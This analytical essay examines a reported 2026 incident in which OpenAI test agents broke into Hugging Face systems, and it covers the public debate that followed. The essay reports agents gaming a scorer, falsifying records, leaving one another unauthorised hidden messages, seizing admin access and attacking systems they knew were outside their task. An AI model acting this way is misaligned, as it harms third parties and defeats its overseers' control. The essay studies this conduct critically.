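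The investigators found that the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Early accounts of the break-in were partly wrong. Most said the agents were stealing an answer key, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had not explicitly been hacking Hugging Face and may not have considered their work cheating.

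The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are therefore approximate, but the break-in is not in doubt, since Hugging Face detected it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

### Misalignment or negligence

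People who worry about catastrophe had long predicted something like this. OpenAI wanted its agents to demonstrate a skill, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. People who worry about catastrophe also usually argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in passwords or shared infrastructure.

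Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying she expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring progress towards a takeover.

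The incident also differed in some respects from the usual argument for catastrophic risk. A system pursuing a goal is supposed to avoid being shut down, but some of these agents ended their own runs early, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for other agents. One could say that the goal belonged to the group, but this is an after-the-fact explanation. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that falsified their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

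Critics of the company can describe the same events as negligence. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff, who found that agents in an ExploitGym test were exchanging messages and using the shared system to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the system, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaw they had used and resumed its cyberattack tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

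OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that software that monitors agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company was not running that software on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

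The writer Richard Seymour favours this account. According to Internazionale's Italian summary of his argument, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he points out that OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions. He concludes that the programs did what OpenAI had set them up to do and did not rebel.

He is right about the tools and the restrictions. But OpenAI had set the agents up through both their instructions and their training. OpenAI told them to use one flaw and said that any other approach would fail. If their training made them look for other approaches anyway, it led them to do the opposite of what OpenAI asked, which is misalignment.

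### The charge of denialism

Casey Newton lost patience with people who dismissed the incident. In *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer the week after OpenAI admitted its role, he replies to people who had argued with him on Bluesky. One called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Another wrote that "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." A third said the model wasn't sentient and had learned from hacker stories on Reddit and science fiction.

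Newton calls such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI". He compares the first to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. He responds to the second that the agents broke in because developers train them to achieve objectives, and that they are going to increasing lengths to do so. He considers the third irrelevant, because a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the thief is sentient. He adds that if science fiction did teach models to behave this way, that is more worrying.

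Newton is right to reject the marketing theory. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it, and a company that wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Newton concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' capabilities. He later had a better answer to the claim about prompts, because the investigators' report showed that the prompts had ruled out the approaches the agents took.

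But "denialism" fits people who think nothing important happened, not everyone who objects to talk of rogue agents. Someone can accept every finding and still blame OpenAI, as Newton himself partly does. He writes that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour, that they don't fully control those models, and that the attack demonstrated both. The people he quotes were ordinary Bluesky users, not the critics who have written books and papers about AI hype. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

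### Ascribed goals and real ones

Seymour gives a more careful version of the argument that models have no intentions. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) responds to the extinction warnings that AI researchers issued in September, but its argument applies equally to the July break-in. Seymour writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, it is a fixed function that runs whenever someone uses it, with no inner life and no "active persistence over time".

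Seymour accepts that researchers may find it useful to talk about a model's goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. But Seymour says a goal in this sense is only a regular pattern in the output and "not a real cause". He thinks warnings of catastrophe depend on mistaking a goal that observers have ascribed to a system for something inside it that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

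The thermostat is a good example, but it supports his case less than he thinks. Someone who treats a thermostat as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees will correctly predict that opening a window in January will make the boiler run longer. The "want" is not a separate cause from the wiring, but the boiler still burns more gas, and she can plan for the bill without settling whether thermostats want things. Similarly, a security team that treated OpenAI's agents as if they wanted a passing score could have predicted that blocking one route to the internet would make them look for another.

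Seymour's more important claim is that an ascribed goal can't generate others, and a thermostat doesn't acquire new goals. But something very like one goal generating another does happen in an agent. The agent writes out its intermediate steps, and the model takes that text as input when it produces the next step. If the agent writes that the next step is to find a password, that sentence helps to cause the search for one, in the sense that a different sentence could have led to a different action.

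The goals also outlasted individual agents. One agent running short of computing budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget left. The second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The investigators randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with it. Seymour is right that the model alone is a fixed function with no memory between uses. But OpenAI was running the model with tools, and the agents had found somewhere to leave notes, so the system as a whole persisted.

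Ascribing a goal to a system is therefore enough for predicting danger if it lets people predict what the system will do, whether or not the system understands anything. But this reply works only if the predictions are good. Someone who assumed that the agents simply wanted a high score, without knowing what they assumed about the scorer, would have wrongly expected them to submit the answers they already had. She also would not have expected some of them to give up their own chances to help others.

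Seymour's objection is strongest where he says that ascribing goals works in "tested circumstances", because the argument for catastrophe is about much more capable systems in circumstances that nobody has tested. The break-in makes it harder to say that ascribed goals are useless for prediction, but it doesn't show that they will predict what those systems do.

### Describing software without making it a person

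In June 2026, a month before the break-in, Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie published advice on how to describe AI without treating it as a person. Bender thinks that talking about AI as a person also affects how people talk about one another. According to Voices of VR, she cites a 1985 lecture by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned that people who describe machines in human terms also come to describe humans in mechanical ones.

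OpenAI's announcement shows why such advice is useful. OpenAI wrote that the models, "operating under reduced safeguards", had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities and accessed other companies' systems. The models are the subject of every verb, and the sentence doesn't mention who reduced the safeguards. It would be just as accurate, and much clearer about who made the decisions, to write that OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its software, ran it, and failed to stop it from breaking into another company.

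The advice also helps with the agents' own words. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and the investigators describe such messages as expressing great excitement. Nobody needs to decide whether the agent was excited, because the useful information is that it found the message board. Similarly, instead of saying that agents knew the attack was wrong, a writer can say that they generated text describing it as outside their task and then carried it out. This wording is clumsier, but it still shows that the problem was not a lack of information, which is what matters for safety.

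The word "goal" is harder to avoid, because hundreds of separate runs took different actions that all served the same purpose. A description without that purpose would be a long list of commands. Engineers need some word for what those actions had in common, and they can use "goal" without claiming that the software has feelings or deserves blame.

Willison files the incident on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks". The phrase avoids dramatizing it as the work of a rogue machine, but "accidental" could suggest that the company was just unlucky, even though it had received several warnings.

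### Who is responsible

Whether the agents had goals of their own matters less for OpenAI's responsibility than either side tends to assume. A dog has its own goals in the ordinary sense, but its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone, and the owner has less excuse if it has bitten before. OpenAI had seen its agents break out in the weeks before the attack and had restarted the tests anyway. Even if the agents pursued their own goals, that doesn't excuse the company.

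The critics are therefore right to object when people talk about rogue agents as if nobody had been running them. But they can hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the agents were misaligned. If anything, misalignment strengthens the case against the company, because a developer that knows its software may pursue unintended goals has more reason to confine it properly than one that expects it to follow instructions.

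The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A lack of malicious intent could help OpenAI against a criminal charge, but much less against a claim of negligence.

Some writers on the left already combine the two concerns. Eight days before it published Seymour's article, Jacobin ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) by the journalist Garrison Lovely, which treats existential risk as real and argues that managing it means confronting the industry's concentrated power.

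### What evidence would separate the two accounts

If the negligence account is right, and poor confinement and broken tests were the whole problem, fixing OpenAI's procedures should be enough. Agents with solvable tasks should mostly do as they are told, and better barriers should prevent further break-ins. If the misalignment account is right, and training has given the models a lasting tendency to pursue a score by any available means, similar behaviour should appear in other tasks and at other companies, and agents should keep looking for ways around new barriers.

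Some evidence already suggests a wider problem. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, starting during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. According to Newton's second article, AISI found that every model it tested in a recent study of cyberattack skills tried to cheat at least sometimes.

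Other evidence supports a narrower explanation. MINT Research reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI could remove such tasks from its tests, but people also give agents impossible jobs outside tests. The agents also kept to some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the first dropped the idea.

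The most useful evidence would come from running the same model again under different conditions. Researchers could give it only solvable tasks, tell it truthfully that nobody would check how it got its answers, or see whether it still broke the rules when doing so would clearly hurt someone. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

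## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician and Anthropic researcher, resigned thirteen days after OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He posted his reasons on X on 8 September, and the posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

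Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to win the race because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. In later interviews, collected in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that current models pose no risk of extinction because the worst they can do is break into systems and damage infrastructure. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and thought events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

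Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal estimate and that he considers the risk from today's models low. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable systems, also backed Coxon in a personal capacity. On the same day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

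Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm, when Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had issued similar warnings for years. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The summer's security incidents probably explain the stronger reaction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the Hugging Face break-in to the first cockroach in a kitchen. Anthropic and Meta soon admitted that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use across the industry.

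On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. He promised that Anthropic would admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless", but says that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Within four days, the best-known warning had changed from an employee's call to stop improving the models to Amodei's call to improve them more carefully.

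### Whether the warnings were advertising

Wonkette's explanation is that people treat any madness as legitimate if it raises share prices. The article also says Coxon believes computers are sentient, but the posts quoted in news reports don't claim this. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings criti-hype. He means the self-criticism that insiders use to make their own product sound powerful, which differs from Lee Vinsel's sense of the word.

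Coxon had denied that he was engaged in "a marketing stunt", and the timing of his departure supports this. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. Someone trying to profit from a rise in the company's value would have waited until he owned them. Alex Kantrowitz points out in his newsletter Big Technology that speaking out can still help a whistleblower's career, since it may lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. That would give Coxon a motive, but one unrelated to selling Anthropic's products.

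Some critics make a more careful version of the charge, accepting that the people giving the warnings mean them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars, and so have to persuade investors that they own something extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Richard Seymour similarly argues that the warners are sincere but their warnings attract capital anyway. These critics don't accuse anyone of lying, so Coxon's lost shares are no evidence against their argument. Testing it means looking at what happened to the companies.

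If Serazio and Seymour are right, money should have been easier to raise after the warnings. On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Three weeks of headlines about extinction had evidently not made the company cautious about the valuation it sought. But OpenAI's revenue had grown fast, and it had just launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Either could explain a higher valuation even if the warnings had no effect.

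Public share prices can't settle the matter, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public by September, and the prices of suppliers such as Nvidia move for too many other reasons. A fair test would compare what private investors offered for the two companies' shares just before and just after 8 September.

Kantrowitz thinks the warnings hurt the companies. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. If the warnings were marketing, he writes, they were "a massive failure". OpenAI was seeking money at a higher valuation, which counts against his view, though a company can ask for a valuation without getting it. His argument also concerns what the warnings might lead to, and Congress had not paused anything.

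The marketing theory predicts that companies will use the alarm to ask for rules that leave their business intact. The White House accord of 29 September, which relied on self-policing, fits that prediction well. The proposed ban on superintelligence does not, because it would outlaw the product the companies have staked their future on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it anyway. Critics who treat "the industry" as united miss this conflict between executives and some of their staff.

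In his own research, Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they stressed efficiency and helping people start or run businesses. The commercials he describes advertise AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or handling a eulogy. So in messages they pay for and fully control, AI companies promise convenience. Serazio could answer that commercials are aimed at customers and talk of extinction at investors. But he also presents talk of extinction as a pitch to customers when he jokes that a system able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

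The evidence does not show whether talk of extinction helps the companies raise money, and it gives little support to the claim that Coxon spoke in order to help them.

### Who counts as an expert

Emily Bender objected to how journalists decided whom to believe. Prospect quotes her lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters respond to people from the industry with astonishment and belief, whether they promise abundance or disaster, but ignore the industry's critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Newsnight's presenter responded to Hinton with "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants many other kinds of expertise to count.

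Coxon knows things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how quickly unreleased models are improving and what his colleagues say in private. But three years of pretraining research don't teach anyone how a power grid fails, how fast an epidemic spreads or whether an army would notice that someone had taken over its computers. Any extinction scenario would have to involve some of these things, and engineers, epidemiologists and soldiers know more about them. Bender is right that reporters should have asked such people. The same standard applies to linguists such as Bender, whose field doesn't equip them to say what the next model will be able to do.

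Other experts also need access to the models. According to CBS News, Anthropic had just disclosed that it had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, had done some of the best independent testing of Mythos Preview.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave up his job over autonomous weapons and still ranks extinction as the greater danger. He is only one counterexample to the critics' charge that people who talk about extinction neglect real harms.

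The journalist Kelsey Piper complains, with some justification, that the critics' list of "real" harms keeps changing. Prospect counts attacks on essential internet services and help with biological weapons among the real risks, and Jones is worried about rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure. None of these dangers was among the three harms that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors accused the pause letter of ignoring in 2023. Critics can reasonably add harms as the technology advances, and data workers are still badly paid. But critics who add cyberattacks and bioweapons are accepting part of what the people they call doomers had said.

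### What a 10 per cent estimate means

Kantrowitz believes that many people in the industry are sincerely afraid, but he calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". He thinks putting a percentage on guesswork only makes it look like mathematics. Jones mocks the round numbers.

Anyone can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, but nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, not a measurement of anything outside his head. It means that he thinks extinction within a decade is more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Other people can infer from it how worried he is and roughly how much he ought to be willing to give up to prevent extinction.

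Even waiting ten years would hardly show whether he was right. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. The reader can check the forecasts only if humanity survives, and the first forecaster gave that a 90 per cent chance and the second a 99.9 per cent chance. Survival should therefore lower the reader's confidence in the first forecaster only from 50 per cent to about 47.

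An estimate is more useful when its author breaks it into parts, as Joseph Carlsmith did. To use invented numbers, one person might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40 per cent chance that it is then misaligned, and a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent. A second person might accept the last two figures but put the first at 2 per cent, which lowers the total to 0.4 per cent. They would then know that they disagree about engineering, and could look for evidence on that question.

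Hubinger's post contained no such breakdown, so readers can't tell which step worries him most. Common Dreams reports Hinton's own estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, but he and Hubinger draw on much the same research, so their figures aren't independent and Hinton's agreement adds less support than it seems to.

Kantrowitz's objection also applies to people who say there is no risk. In November the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." That amounts to an estimate of zero, which is a bolder claim than 10 per cent and needs at least as much support.

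### Whether AI is improving itself

Cal Newport thinks the chance that these companies will build superintelligence is close to zero. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He says that "many, many" technical innovations are missing, and that the companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will make those innovations for them, an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

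One of Newport's readers replied by citing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. When its maker, ARC Prize, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with extra software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Another reader objected that such tests measure narrow, well-contained skills, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, a sceptic could have cited these puzzles in March as proof that something essential was missing, and by September most of that gap had closed. Newport doesn't list the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell how many remain.

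His conclusion might not be reassuring even if he is right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that an AI system can be very dangerous once it exceeds enough human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed all of them.

Coxon's warning depends most on recursive self-improvement. Jones says there is no evidence of it, and Kantrowitz describes it as a research goal. According to Financial Express, however, Pachocki wrote in an essay dated 6 September that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in another essay that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Both men can see company results that the public can't, and both have a lot of money at stake.

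In figures published on 17 September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude led. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

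A large rise in automation may bring only a modest rise in speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. It would have to hand over half the work to double its speed. The true gain could be smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to check its work, or larger, if Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

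Faster research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion either, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a company took 12 months to produce its latest model and now works 1.35 times as fast. If the next model takes 20 per cent more work, it will be ready in just under 11 months. If it takes 50 per cent more work, it will need more than 13 months, and progress will slow despite the automation. An explosion would require speed to increase more than difficulty with each new model. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how quickly the difficulty is growing.

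Jones is wrong if he means that AI does not contribute to AI research, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the self-reinforcing loop that Coxon fears. Sceptics should be careful about relying on this lack of evidence for long, because the share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, by the company's own figures, and could change greatly in the next six.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

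Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to stop such a loop from starting. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates their bill to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and says that Sanders's office cited the summer's break-ins to justify it. They presented it to the press on 23 September with the endorsements from AI company employees. Coxon's posts therefore brought the bill a larger audience but did not prompt it.

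Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A company that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

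The definition of superintelligence needs work, which matters a good deal because the penalty is 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary defines it to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale do that. Common Dreams reports a narrower wording, under which the system would have to exceed human abilities across most domains.

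Critics of AI hype had given up on Sanders months earlier. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode recorded on 4 May, Bender and Hanna (2026) watched clips of a panel Sanders had held with Max Tegmark and others on the existential threat of AI. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy specialist at Northeastern University. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Maréchal found the panel all the more baffling because she had attended an event he held with union leaders a few weeks before and thought it excellent.

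Maréchal objected mainly to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Those weapons exist, she said, and everyone understands that people decide whether to use them, whereas the panel assigned all the agency to an imaginary machine. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Sanders's bill, which would punish the people and companies that build the machine. Bender objected to a treaty, arguing that arms treaties bind governments, while AI belongs to private companies. But the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to control private companies, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

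David Krueger, also on the panel, said that the danger came from autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that an agent is a text-producing machine connected to other software so that "random actions" happen in the world. She was right about how developers build agents, but "random" was a poor description of how agents behave. Two months after the panel, OpenAI's agents spent days in coordinated attacks to find out how a scorer worked.

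Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a broader case against laws like this one. Prospect quotes his warning that when regulators focus on a "future fantasy", they lose sight of where power really lies and neglect the technology people already have. The sponsors' summary does leave out discrimination, pay and privacy. But part of the bill does address existing technology. The new agency would also supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and models from three companies had carried out such attacks by the time Sanders met the press.

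Newport, who regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, also wants governments to intervene. He blames the belief in superintelligence for OpenAI's recklessness in July, because he thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. He wants the companies to make useful products under ordinary safety rules, and no longer expects them to do so voluntarily. A legislator could act on his argument by supporting the bill to forbid superintelligence, even without believing that anyone will ever build it.

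When Timnit Gebru made her charge of regulatory capture on Democracy Now!, she also called claims of existential risk overblown. The charge doesn't fit Sanders's bill, which offers the companies nothing.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. On 22 September Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He had also directed his officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, and in those terms Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would read as a ban on all AI. He thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

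By late November Sanders was urging "the new Democratic majority" to pass the ban, a pause and a national moratorium on data centres, though Trump could still veto all three. The moratorium would address a present harm that Bender has often raised. Campaigners had just marched in London against the risk of human extinction from AI, and Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Wang asked the industry to behave differently, but Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that he didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

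Gebru returned to the subject on CNN around the start of December. According to Fakti, she said hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between nations were drawing attention away from discrimination by algorithms, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. She wants citizens to help decide which technologies get built and who is accountable for them. A vote in Congress on whether to allow superintelligence would be a decision of that kind, although she would probably have put a different question to a vote.
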